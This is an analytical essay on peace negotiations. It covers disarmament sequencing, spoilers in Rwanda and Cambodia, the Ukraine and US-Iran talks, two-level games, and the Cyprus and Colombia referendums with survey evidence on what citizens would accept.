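In many of the civil wars Walter studied, negotiators settled political and economic questions first and left security, which proved the hardest, until last. Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let his opponent have every seat in Parliament than the reverse. Agreement on land or elections may therefore be a poor guide to how close the parties are to a settlement.

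### The order of steps

Governments usually want rebels to disarm before political reform, because a party that still has an army can run in an election and go back to war if it loses. Rebels want reform first, because a government has less reason to deliver it once they have disarmed.

Disarming in reciprocal stages may satisfy both sides. Suppose B gives up only some of its weapons, which raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.58. Attacking is now worth 0.48 to A (0.58 minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting), still less than the 0.5 it has under the deal. A then gives up enough weapons to restore the balance, and they repeat the process. Any stage is safe if it raises A's chance of winning by less than 0.1.

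Walter doubts that parties can manage this without outside help. Military strength may not decline smoothly, because below some threshold a force can no longer defend itself. The enemy can wait for that moment. In the example, the last stage alone might raise A's chance from 0.5 to 0.8. She adds that even a 5 percent risk of annihilation may make a plan unacceptable.

Colombia's 2016 accord put disarmament early in its fifteen-year schedule. The FARC's former fighters now depend on politics and international pressure to get the rest of what the government promised them.

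### Oslo

The Oslo process is a hard case for anyone who recommends postponing the most difficult issues. In September 1993, Israel and the PLO recognised each other and agreed on a five-year period of limited Palestinian self-government. They left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders to later talks, which never produced an agreement. Fortna says the conflict resumed in 2000.

Critics of the postponement argue that it gave both sides time to strengthen their positions before the real bargaining started. Israel kept building settlements on land whose future the two sides had yet to negotiate, and the PLO had already granted recognition, one of its most valuable concessions. Israelis saw their army withdraw from territory while attacks on them continued. There was no guarantor to penalise either side for violations, and the accord did not specify what would happen if the five years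 ended without a final agreement.

But the two leaderships could hardly have agreed on Jerusalem in 1993, so the alternative to postponing it was probably no accord. They also failed to agree when they took up the postponed issues at Camp David in 2000. Violent opponents and unprepared publics also damaged the process, and a single case cannot show which cause mattered most. Still, the settlements suggest that it is dangerous to postpone an issue that one side can change on the ground in the meantime.

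### The case for leaving terms open

Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, argues that mediators should expect settlements to remain unfinished. Many of today's wars involve several armed groups and foreign backers, so comprehensive agreements are rarely possible. The organisation recommends a series of small agreements that the parties keep revising.

This has some advantages. Nobody has to accept a permanent defeat, and groups that stay out at first can join later, as several did after Burundi's ceasefire in 2000. It also stops wartime leaders from writing their divisions into a permanent constitution. The Dayton agreement in Bosnia and the Ta'if agreement in Lebanon divided power along ethnic or religious lines, and those divisions remain.

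Temporary arrangements also carry risks. Libya's unity government of 2021 was supposed to last one year, but it entrenched itself. In Sudan, the generals who were sharing power with civilians seized all of it in 2021, and a clash between former partners returned the country to violence in 2023. Conciliation Resources accepts that open-ended settlements need guarantees and vetoes, and suggests clauses that set an end date for temporary arrangements and specify what will replace them.

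B refused its deal with A because A could reopen the terms. Whether leaving terms open makes this problem worse depends on which terms they are. The parties can safely postpone a decision about the language of schools if each side will still be strong enough, or well enough protected, to refuse a bad offer later. Postponing a decision about who will command the army is much more dangerous.

### The plans for Ukraine

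In November 2025, President Trump pressed Ukraine to accept a 28-point peace plan. Many people saw it as heavily favouring Russia, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends*. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* describes some of the terms. Ukraine would recognise Crimea and the Donbas as Russian, accept a freeze along the front line in two other regions, limit its forces to 600,000 and agree to a full amnesty. Russia would be able to rejoin the world economy and the G8. If it attacked again, the main penalties would be renewed sanctions and the loss of recognition for its gains.

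The plan would have taken away part of the advantage that states have over rebels when making peace. Ukraine would have lost land and the freedom to enlarge its army, neither of which it could quickly recover, in exchange for promises that Russia could break overnight. The troop limit may have mattered less than the land, because a force of 600,000 active troops could still be one of the ten largest in the world, according to CSIS. Ukraine has already had a bad experience with such an exchange. Under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 despite those assurances.

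CSIS had experts rate possible terms for a settlement in Ukraine, then gave the same survey to a language model. Both rated limits on Ukraine's army and recognition of Russian control as likely to break a deal. The model rated demilitarised zones and peacekeepers more favourably than the experts did, and sanctions relief less favourably. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the model's ratings may reflect what similar experts have written.

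After a backlash, Ukrainian and American negotiators revised the plan in Geneva (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). They left troop limits, future borders and a ban on NATO deployments for later talks (Daily Sabah, *Zelenskyy says Kyiv ready to advance US-backed peace plan*), a postponement that recalls Oslo. By 9 December there were three documents: a 20-point framework, a text on security guarantees and one on reconstruction (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Peace deal, security guarantees, reconstruction*). The changes suited Kyiv better, but the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had considered the original plan workable.

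American officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that their offer of guarantees would not be available "forever". They planned to seek the Senate's approval but did not say whether the guarantees would have treaty status. In January 2026, President Zelensky said the text was ready and needed only a time and place for signing, according to *Ukraine says US security guarantees deal '100% ready'* (Mazumdaru, 2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US security guarantees for Ukraine ‘100% ready’ after Abu Dhabi talks* (2026) adds that both countries' legislatures would then have to ratify it. Ratification could make the promise more credible by making it harder for a later president to abandon.

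Ten months later, negotiators were still discussing guarantees. Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 and announced only one agreement, a large prisoner exchange. Officials in Kyiv said privately that Russia had refused to discuss a ceasefire or territory, according to Meduza's *Three days of Ukraine peace talks and diplomatic meetings* (2026). Accounts of the guarantees differ. The American envoy Jared Kushner claimed "significant progress" in Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), while Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports no progress on long-term guarantees. The prisoner exchange, an example of an easy issue, matters enormously to the prisoners but is little evidence of whether either side would keep a promise about land.

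In early December, Ukraine's European allies agreed on a format for peace talks with Russia, with separate groups for territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees and European security. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that the allies would lift sanctions gradually as Russia complied with an agreement and reinstate them immediately if it broke the terms. This would deter Russia only if it expected the sanctions to return and their harm to outweigh the gains from an attack. The United States has already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy, which leaves less relief to offer and may weaken the threat.

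The governments also disagree about what should come first. RBC reports that France and the three Baltic states want an immediate ceasefire so talks can begin, while the Kremlin says the aim should be peace, not a temporary truce. A ceasefire would save lives at once, but either army could use it to regroup. Talking while the war continues avoids that risk and lets the side that expects to advance keep up military pressure.

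The main obstacle may be Russia's unwillingness to settle rather than sequencing. According to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026), Britain and France accuse Russia of stalling, and the American secretary of state has reportedly said that Russia is not serious about negotiating. Walter's theory has no remedy for that, since a guarantee cannot end a war if one side prefers fighting to any terms it could get. Russia had not accepted the European format by 7 December. The Kremlin said that day that it was too early to call the process stalled, but that there were no plans for another three-way round before the end of the year.

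## Spoilers: who wrecks agreements, and why

Guarantees help parties that would keep an agreement if they felt safe, but some parties want more than safety. Stedman (2000) argues in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* that even perfectly designed power-sharing is useless if one side does not want to share power. His 1997 article of the same title defines spoilers as leaders or parties that believe an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and that use violence to undermine it.

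### Stedman's types

Spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a deal. An inside spoiler signs the deal and then breaks its main obligations. It usually works by stealth, complying enough to look sincere while keeping its army ready. An outside spoiler never joined the deal, either by choice or because the others excluded it, and tends to use open violence such as assassinating moderates.

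Stedman also sorts spoilers by what they want, and matches a response to each type.

| Type | Aims | Stedman's examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific things, such as a share of power or safety for its followers | RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique | Inducement: meet its demands, if the other parties can accept them |
| Greedy | More when fighting is cheap, less when it is costly | UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola | Socialisation: set rules of conduct, then reward or punish the party according to them |
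| Total | All the power, whatever the cost | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia; Hutu extremists in Rwanda | Coercion: defeat it, or go ahead without it |

A limited spoiler may still make great sacrifices for its aims. Concessions can encourage a greedy spoiler to ask for more, and they strengthen a total spoiler. Threats rarely work on a total spoiler either, because it cares little about costs, and a threat to withdraw peacekeepers offers it what it wants. Few governments will risk a war to defeat a total spoiler. Stedman's alternative is the "departing-train" strategy, in which outsiders announce that the peace process will continue with or without the spoiler, and protect the parties that take part.

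### Rwanda and Cambodia

In Rwanda, the UN treated two spoilers as one. President Juvénal Habyarimana had signed the 1993 accord with the Tutsi-led rebels but kept delaying the transitional government it called for. The CDR, a Hutu extremist party, was outside the accord because the rebels had vetoed a role for it in the government. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, reported a defector's warning that militias were training for genocide and planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the UN out. UN headquarters told him to search for weapons only alongside local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

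On 5 April the Security Council warned that the UN would leave if the parties did not carry out the accord. Habyarimana gave in the next day, and assassins killed him on his way home that night. The genocide began immediately. Stedman concludes that Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who had stalled out of fear of his own followers, so the threat worked on him. But the CDR, a total spoiler, could see from the same threat how little the outside world was committed to the accord. Habyarimana was much harder to diagnose at the time, because his delays also fitted the theory that he was an extremist himself.

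The UN did better in Cambodia against the Khmer Rouge, which was responsible for nearly 2 million deaths in its three years in power. The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris peace agreement of 1991, but in June 1992 it refused to disarm. It demanded that the UN dismantle the government's administration and expel ethnic Vietnamese. Yasushi Akashi, who led the UN mission, concluded that these demands would destroy the agreement. One of his generals wanted a show of force, but Akashi expected that the countries contributing troops would oppose a war.

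Instead, the UN kept to its plan for elections in May 1993 and moved its peacekeepers to protect them. It also used soldiers from the other Cambodian factions to provide security. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's patrons, came to support the elections, and the Khmer Rouge remained free to rejoin the process. It attacked UN personnel that spring but did not launch an offensive against the vote, which took place as planned.

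### How an attack destroys trust

Most spoilers are too weak to stop a settlement by force. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) uses game theory to explain how spoilers can succeed anyway. An attack by spoilers on one side makes the other side doubt that the moderates it is negotiating with will keep their promises.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the moderates' leader sincerely wants peace, and it will continue the process as long as that chance is at least 0.5. If he is insincere, extremists who plan an attack will succeed nine times out of ten. If he is sincere and strong, they will succeed only twice in ten. After one successful attack, the chance that a leader who looks strong is sincere falls to:

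(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

The government abandons the process. If the leader instead looks weak, so that extremists would succeed eight times out of ten even if he were sincere, the same calculation gives 0.67 and the process continues. Attacks do the most damage when moderates look strong, because the other side concludes that the moderates could have stopped the violence and chose not to.

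Low trust makes a peace process more fragile, but it is not enough by itself to make the process fail. If trust in a weak leader starts at 0.55, it falls only to 0.52 after an attack. High trust can protect even a strong leader. If the government's trust starts at 0.9, it is still 0.67 after an attack. Outsiders who train the moderates' police may therefore prevent some attacks but make each one that gets through more damaging.

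The main evidence comes from the Oslo process. Hamas carried out attacks around the time of the 1993 and 1994 agreements, but the talks continued. In 1994 only 35 percent of Israelis believed that the PLO could control terrorism. PLO leader Yasser Arafat won 88 percent of the vote in the Palestinian election of January 1996. Hamas began a new bombing campaign the following month, Israeli support for the process fell sharply, and the Labor government lost the May election to the more hard-line Likud. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), argue that Israelis by then saw Arafat as able but unwilling to suppress Hamas.

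Later work found a similar pattern. The Algemeiner's *New Study Evaluates Major Drivers of Palestinian Terrorism* reports that Islamist groups' monthly attacks rose by 84 percent in the three months before Israeli elections between 1987 and 2004, but only under Labor governments. However, Labor was the incumbent in only two of those elections. Hamas may have been avenging Israel's assassination of its leading bomb-maker before the 1996 election, and a Palestinian uprising was under way before the 2001 election. The model explains the timing well, but it is hard to test on the conflict it was written to explain.

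Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitoring because a government that sees only whether bombs go off cannot tell how hard the other side tried to stop them. Under the Wye agreement of 1998, which Israel and the Palestinians signed despite months of attacks, the CIA was to check whether the Palestinian Authority was fighting terrorism as promised.

### Fixed types or opportunities

Stedman's advice depends on identifying a spoiler's type correctly, but critics doubt that parties have fixed types. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in 2007 that capability and opportunity determine who spoils an agreement. A party with modest aims may demand more if it sees a chance of winning, and a party that wants everything may settle if it has no chance.

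Both RENAMO and UNITA lost elections that were supposed to end civil wars. RENAMO accepted the result and disarmed, but UNITA went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. Stedman argues that whether spoilers succeed depends mainly on how outsiders handle them, and that the right approach depends on the type of spoiler. The UN met expensive demands from RENAMO, a limited spoiler, while outsiders kept offering UNITA, a greedy one, a role in negotiations even after it had returned to war. Greenhill and Major focus instead on whether each movement still had the means to fight. The two explanations overlap, because Stedman's greedy spoiler already adjusts its aims to the likely losses and risks. The departing-train strategy also works partly by reducing what a spoiler can do. China helped that strategy in Cambodia by stopping its aid to the Khmer Rouge after the agreement.

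The choice between them matters most when outsiders decide whom to watch. Akashi concentrated on the Khmer Rouge, the obvious fanatics. But the government's police were assaulting and killing opposition members, and some of his human rights officials had warned him about this. When the government's party lost the election, it alleged fraud and organized riots, and some of its officials declared that part of the country had seceded. Stedman counts this as a failure to manage a greedy spoiler. Monitors who asked which parties had the power to overturn the result would have had good reason to watch the government from the start.

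Spoiling also extends beyond the famous fanatics. Reiter compiled a global dataset of spoiling and finds that it occurs in predictable circumstances and threatens peace only under specific conditions. Spoilers try to change an agreement about as often as they try to end it.

### Peaceful opponents and the spoiler label

Colombians who campaigned against the 2016 accord defeated it in a referendum. They were not spoilers by Stedman's definition, because they used no violence. GSDRC's *peace building and spoilers*, a summary of a journal article, uses a wider definition that covers groups trying to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement by "various means". The "No" campaign would count as a spoiler under this definition, even though the negotiators later accepted most of the opposition's demands.

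The narrower definition is more useful because a mediator needs to persuade peaceful opponents or change the terms, and needs to protect people from violent ones. Stedman doesn't apply his own test strictly, though, since he classifies Habyarimana as a spoiler mainly for stalling. By that standard, any elected government that stalls on a peace agreement could count as a spoiler.

Calling a party a spoiler also implies that the deal deserved to succeed. Critics find Stedman's definition pejorative as well as narrow, according to an essay published by E-International Relations. In his framework, the outsiders who oversee an agreement judge which demands are legitimate, and they have often helped write its terms. The Khmer Rouge complained that the UN had not taken control of the Cambodian government's administration, and Stedman concedes the complaint had some merit. According to the GSDRC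 summary, imposed or badly designed peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling.

### The US-Iran memorandum

The memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 shows how hard the label "spoiler" can be to apply. Connie Peck, who founded a UN training programme in peacemaking, writes in Asia Times that fighting threatened the memorandum within days. The first of its 14 points required all military operations to stop, including in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran. Neither Israel nor Hezbollah was a party to the memorandum, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it therefore did not oblige Israel to withdraw from Lebanon.

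The fighting there delayed the next round of talks, and Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz again. When the delegations met in Switzerland on 21 June, President Trump told Fox News that Iran's negotiators would have no country to return to unless the strait stayed open. The Iranians walked out but came back. After about 18 hours, the two sides had a 60-day road map towards a final deal, a hotline for the strait and a body to prevent escalation in Lebanon.

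Four days later, Iranian hardliners attacked a ship trying to leave the strait. Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian missile and drone sites, and hardliners in Iran's Revolutionary Guards then attacked American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. The hotline was apparently not working.

Peck classes Israel, Hezbollah and the Iranian hardliners as total spoilers and Trump as a greedy one. The evidence for calling Israel and Hezbollah total spoilers is thin. Both had violated ceasefires, but Israel had also agreed with Lebanon's government to withdraw in stages as Hezbollah disarmed. Hezbollah refused to disarm until Israel had withdrawn completely, which could be a total spoiler's excuse or an ordinary fear of going first.

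Peck credits the mediators with a departing-train strategy, which requires a process that can go ahead without the spoilers. But the memorandum's first clause made the process depend on two armed forces that had not agreed to it. Peck criticises the clause for this, and blames vague wording for the dispute over the strait. The memorandum also had no neutral overseer with the power to enforce it. The United States was a signatory, but it was also a belligerent and Israel's patron.

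### Neighbouring states

Foreign governments have become more involved in other countries' civil wars. *Taking the bull by the horns* (Nathan, Aeby and colleagues, 2025) examines nine peace processes in conflicts where nearby states had sent troops or arms, used force or sheltered rebels. Only the Central American process of the late 1980s fully succeeded. Congo's talks from 1998 to 2003 and Yemen's 2022 truce partly succeeded, and the other six failed.

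Foreign involvement in a war makes the conflict less likely to ripen for settlement. A rebel group that can count on foreign weapons has less reason to fear defeat. A government that fights through proxies suffers little of the damage, so it may tolerate a stalemate that devastates the country at war. Ogutcu Fu argues in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* that states that intervened in a war continue to shape their former ally's decisions even after an agreement.

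Mediators have often ignored neighbouring states' involvement in a war. In the Minsk talks on Ukraine, France and Germany treated Russia as a fellow mediator instead of a belligerent. The regional organisation that mediated in South Sudan from 2013 to 2015 included Uganda, which gave the government military support, and Sudan, which sent ammunition to its opponents. An agreement cannot restrain a foreign army if the mediators do not acknowledge it. Nathan and colleagues conclude that mediators have to deal with neighbouring states openly, though they do not claim that this is enough. Nine selected cases cannot show how much difference it makes, since the wars that draw in neighbours may be harder to settle anyway.

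### When war pays

Fairer terms may satisfy a limited spoiler with a real grievance, but they may not sway a commander who profits from the war. In the earlier example, A had a 0.7 chance of winning the territory and fighting cost each side 0.1, so B expected 0.2 from war and A would concede up to 0.4. If B's commander also earns 0.3 from a mine he controls only while the war lasts, war is worth 0.5 to him, and he will refuse any division that A would accept.

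Outsiders could cut his income by closing the border to his exports. If that reduced it to 0.1, he would settle for 0.3, and a bargaining range would reappear. Outsiders could instead let him keep the mine legally, which would probably be quicker but would reward him for the war and might encourage other commanders to hold out for the same.

In Cambodia, Akashi wanted to tighten border checkpoints so that the Khmer Rouge could not export gems and logs. Much of that trade went through Thailand, where several army generals took part, and Akashi doubted that the Thai government would stop them.

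## Buy-in: whose consent a settlement needs

Buy-in is support for a settlement from those who must ratify it, carry it out or live under it. A commander who profits from a war can block a settlement by force, but people without weapons can also block one by voting against it or refusing to cooperate.

Colombia's 2016 accord needed the consent of several groups. Negotiators for the government and the FARC had to agree on a text. The FARC's commanders had to get their fighters to disarm, and some units refused. President Juan Manuel Santos had promised voters a say, and they rejected the text. The talks also left out the ELN, a smaller guerrilla army, which went on fighting. A mediator who considers only the negotiators can overlook the organisations they speak for, the public that has to ratify the deal, and the groups left out of the talks.

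### Whether a party can deliver its side

In *Party Viability Factors in Peace Negotiations*, Bloom and Dicker (2023) reviewed more than 200 works for the United States Institute of Peace and interviewed practitioners. They found that researchers had paid much more attention to the timing of talks and the content of agreements than to the parties themselves. They argue that a party needs authority to negotiate, to commit itself and to carry out its promises.

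A signature doesn't prove that a settlement has the consent it needs. In the Central African Republic, many representatives signed a peace agreement without any apparent authority over their own leaders and fighters, and many of the groups then defected. In Burundi, rebel parties repeatedly split when their negotiators accepted terms that some factions opposed. Governments can also fail to win the support they need. In the late 1990s, Sri Lanka's government agreed on constitutional amendments with every Tamil party except the Tamil Tigers, but could not get the required two-thirds majority in Parliament.

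Foreign recognition does not give a group authority at home. In 2013 nearly two dozen states recognised the Syrian Opposition Coalition as the opposition's legitimate representative, but several of the strongest armed groups rejected it. In 2017 the Syrian government bypassed the coalition and negotiated a ceasefire at Astana directly with armed groups.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviewees who knew how the talks had ended, so they may have judged a party weak because its deal failed. A mediator can reduce this hindsight bias by testing a party's authority early in the talks. If a rebel delegation agrees to a one-week local ceasefire and its fighters ignore it, the delegation probably cannot get them to disarm either.

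### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables, bargaining with foreign governments at one and with domestic parties, interest groups and voters at the other. Each side has a win-set, which is the set of agreements that would win the necessary support at home. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both win-sets. Ratification need not involve a vote. For example, it fails if a government promises its lenders austerity and the unions refuse to cooperate.

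In the territorial dispute between A and B, both governments would rather accept any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the territory than go to war. Their negotiators agree on 0.7, which gives the two sides equal gains. But B has to hold a referendum, and its median voter, who lives far from the front and fears war less than the government does, would let A have at most 0.65. The voters reject the deal, although they would have accepted one that gave A between 0.6 and 0.65. If B's constitution required a two-thirds majority, and the voter needed to complete that majority would let A have at most 0.58, no deal could succeed even though both governments want one. A's government would go to war rather than accept less than 0.6.

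A demanding public can also be an asset in bargaining. If A knows about the limit of 0.65 in advance, it has to offer B at least 0.35 of the territory instead of 0.3. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. B's negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their voters are, and A has a reason not to believe them.

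Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader cannot get an agreement ratified, as distinct from cases where a leader chooses to break a promise. Outside guarantees can deter a leader who is tempted to cheat, but they do little to help one who has lost a ratification vote. The other side may not be able to tell which kind of defection has occurred, and a leader who has changed his mind can blame his parliament.

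A foreign deal can create a majority at home that did not exist before. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Each policy had supporters inside its own government who had been losing the argument. Putnam argues that they won because each government could present the policy as a concession in return for what it was getting from the others.

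### The Annan Plan for Cyprus

Cyprus became independent in 1960 under an arrangement that shared power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots and gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to intervene. The shared government collapsed amid fighting in 1963. In 1974 Greece's military rulers staged a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded five days later. The Republic of Cyprus lost control of about 37 percent of its territory, and about a third of Greek Cypriots were driven from their homes.

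The United Nations plan of 2004, named after Secretary-General Kofi Annan, would have reunited Cyprus as a decentralised federation. Turkish Cypriots would have given up the town of Morphou, the abandoned suburb of Varosha and some 50 villages. In return, they would have shared power in an internationally recognised state. The two communities voted separately on 24 April, and the plan needed a majority in both. It won 65 percent of the Turkish Cypriot vote, but 76 percent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Turnout was close to 90 percent in both communities.

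The plan lacked the voters' consent, and the two communities' leaders had never agreed on its final text either, because they had let Annan fill in whatever they could not settle. The Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, and the veteran Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktash, then both urged their communities to reject it.

In an exit poll reported in MERIP's *An Ironic Result in Cyprus* (2004), more than 70 percent of Greek Cypriots who voted "no" gave security as their reason. The plan would have let Turkey keep the right to intervene that it had used in 1974. But rejecting the plan did not remove that right, and it left the Turkish army where it was. Some voters may have thought an untested state more dangerous than a familiar division. Others may have been repeating what they had heard in the campaign, since the media raised the security issue constantly.

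The campaign is a second explanation. *Who Supported the Annan Plan?* (Webster and Lordos) reviews two early accounts that blame the short time between the final text and the vote, which was a few weeks, and the media's emphasis on whatever Greek Cypriots would dislike. The two main Greek Cypriot parties, which represented two-thirds of the electorate, supported the plan at first, but most parties opposed it by the time of the vote. *Analysis of the Cyprus referendum on the Annan plan* (Chadjipadelis and Andreadis, 2007) finds that some party leaders influenced how people voted.

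However, the campaign probably enlarged a "no" majority that already existed. More than a third of the "no" voters would have had to switch sides for the plan to pass, which is a lot to attribute to a few weeks of campaigning. Heraclides, in *The Cyprus Problem*, argues that no version of the plan ever had a clear Greek Cypriot majority, and that most Greek Cypriots had been unwilling to accept a loose federation before the plan existed. Turkish Cypriots voted "yes" against Denktash's advice.

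Putnam's theory suggests comparing what each community would have without a deal. Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week after the vote, as UN News reported in *Cyprus misses 'historic chance' as it rejects UN reunification plan, Annan says*. Greek Cypriots would enter the EU whichever way they voted, and a "no" vote would leave them in sole control of the recognised state. Without a deal, Turkish Cypriots faced continued isolation in a territory that only Turkey recognised. This contrast explains the difference between the two results better than the campaign does. If the EU had made membership depend on a settlement, more Greek Cypriots might have accepted the plan, though it is impossible to know whether enough would have.

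The losses from refusing a settlement may also grow with time. *With the 'no' vote the Greek Cypriots voted for partition* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) argues that Greek Cypriots kept their state in exchange for surrendering the north to Turkey for good. Voters in 2004 could reasonably have expected another offer. UN-led talks in 2017 did produce new proposals, but no agreement.

### The Colombian plebiscite

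Colombia's vote was a purer case of involuntary defection, because the government had negotiated the accord itself and campaigned for it. Santos and the FARC's leader signed it on 26 September 2016, and the plebiscite followed six days later. Polls had predicted a comfortable "yes", but the "no" side won by about 54,000 votes out of some 13 million, with turnout below 38 percent.

Opponents attacked the ten guaranteed seats in Congress and the terms that let FARC members avoid prison if they confessed to serious crimes. Álvaro Uribe, a popular former president, led the opposition, while Santos was unpopular. Some churches claimed that the accord would undermine the traditional family. The "no" campaign's manager said afterwards that the campaign had tried to make people vote angry. On voting day, Hurricane Matthew brought heavy rain to the Caribbean coast, where support for the accord was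 strong.

The gap was less than half a percentage point, so almost any of these could have changed the result, and none can be singled out as the cause. Better weather might have produced a "yes" without making the accord any more acceptable to the half of voters who disliked it. Turnout was also so low that each side won the votes of fewer than one in five eligible Colombians. Many of the places that had suffered most from the war supported the accord. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar had killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96 percent voted "yes".

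The negotiators reopened the text and announced a new accord within six weeks. It required the FARC to hand over its assets to compensate victims, excluded foreign judges from the special tribunal, and tightened the rules restricting the movement of people the tribunal convicted. But it still allowed FARC leaders to run for office and kept the ten seats, and Uribe still opposed it.

Santos took the new accord to Congress rather than risk a second plebiscite. Congress approved it at the end of November with no votes against, because opponents walked out. In Putnam's language, Santos enlarged the win-set by changing both the accord's terms and who ratified them. This saved the accord but did not win over those who had voted "no". Many of them felt cheated, and Iván Duque later campaigned on that anger.

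Referendums can still help a settlement. Northern Ireland's voters approved the Belfast Agreement in 1998, which made it harder for opponents to say that politicians had imposed it. The Colombian vote exposed objections that the negotiators had underestimated, many of which they were then able to meet.

### What citizens say they would accept

A mediator would do better to learn voters' limits before drafting a settlement than after voters have rejected it. Mediators can use opinion surveys or, more recently, AI-supported public dialogues. In one type of survey, the conjoint experiment, researchers combine terms at random into hypothetical agreements and ask people to choose between them. Because the terms vary independently, researchers can tell from the choices how much each term matters.

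*Citizens and Peace Mediations in Divided Societies* (Loizides, Psaltis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 817 Greek Cypriots and 804 Turkish Cypriots between November 2019 and March 2020. Each person compared five pairs of settlement packages covering the federal government, territory, compensation for property, the supreme court, and who would oversee the settlement.

Leaving Morphou under Turkish Cypriot administration made Greek Cypriots 11 percentage points less likely to choose a package and Turkish Cypriots 11 points more likely. Replacing the three guarantor states with EU countries gained 15 points among Greek Cypriots and lost 8 among Turkish Cypriots. But the most generous compensation, an average of €300,000 plus guaranteed housing, gained 12 points among Greek Cypriots and 8 among Turkish Cypriots. The researchers used these estimates to predict support for four complete packages:

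| Package | Who would oversee it with the UN | Average compensation | Greek Cypriots choosing it | Turkish Cypriots choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annan Plan | Greece, Turkey and Britain | €50,000 | 33% | 46% |
| UN proposals of 2017 | EU countries such as Ireland | €150,000 | 47% | 45% |
| "New Deal 1" | Countries such as Japan and Canada | €300,000 plus housing | 65% | 53% |
| "New Deal 2" | A third party such as NATO | €300,000 plus housing | 58% | 55% |

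The experiment by Loizides and colleagues does not justify their conclusion that majorities in both communities would support either New Deal. Respondents had to choose one package from each pair, so the average package wins half the time even if everyone hates all of them. A score of 53 percent means that people would choose the package over a random alternative slightly more than half the time. In a referendum, they would compare it with no deal. The survey of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible agreements avoided this problem by asking people to rank the status quo too.

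The researchers reply that real voters also face forced choices, and that the 33 percent of Greek Cypriots who chose the Annan Plan in the experiment is fairly close to the 24 percent who voted for it in the referendum. The match is weaker for Turkish Cypriots, 46 percent of whom chose the plan in the experiment and 65 percent in the referendum, though opinions may have changed in the fifteen years between. With the margin of error, Turkish Cypriot support for New Deal 1 ranges from 48 to 57 percent. The experiment is better evidence of which terms would improve a package than of whether any package would pass.

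*Shaping sustainable peace* (Sudulich, Morgan-Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyses what appears to be the same Cypriot survey, along with a similar 2019 experiment with 738 people in Northern Ireland. Territory divided people most in both places. Turkish Cypriots chose packages that left Morphou under Turkish Cypriot control 58 percent of the time, and Greek Cypriots chose them 38 percent of the time. In Northern Ireland, the territorial issue was where to put the customs border after Brexit, and it divided unionists and nationalists about as much.

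Power-sharing made surprisingly little difference. The two Cypriot communities' preferences differed by less than 5 percentage points on every design for the federal executive, including one that allowed decisions by a simple majority regardless of ethnicity. Unionists and nationalists also largely agreed with each other about power-sharing. Researchers who study peace agreements, by contrast, treat power-sharing as one of the main ways to make a settlement last. Sudulich and colleagues suggest that citizens care more about where they will live and under whose laws than about how a cabinet is formed, which would leave negotiators free to compromise on power-sharing.

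That advice warrants caution. Neither place had seen large-scale fighting for years, and a rebel commander deciding whether to disarm has much more at stake in the make-up of a government than a respondent choosing between two cards. Some of the designs were also hard to understand. People who are indifferent to power-sharing as a constitutional design may still be furious about sharing power with a particular enemy, and a campaign can turn a single clause into a grievance, as opponents did with the FARC's ten seats.

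### Civil society and women at the talks

Another way to build support is to bring more people into the negotiations. Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, tested whether agreements last longer when they include civil society, such as religious associations, women's organisations and trade unions. According to Conciliation Resources' *Civil society peace accords and durability peace*, she examined 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Civil society had a role in 28 of the agreements, either in drafting the text or in the process that followed. In those cases, the risk that the signatories would return to fighting each other was 64 percent lower, after allowing for factors such as economic development and the war's length and intensity.

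*Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018) examined 82 agreements from 42 conflicts between 1989 and 2011. It counted women who signed for a government, a rebel group or civil society, but not those who signed for outside mediators. The estimated risk of renewed fighting at any given time was 90 to 95 percent lower for agreements that women had signed. The median implementation rate over ten years was also higher, at 89 percent for five comprehensive agreements with women signatories and 77 percent for 29 without.

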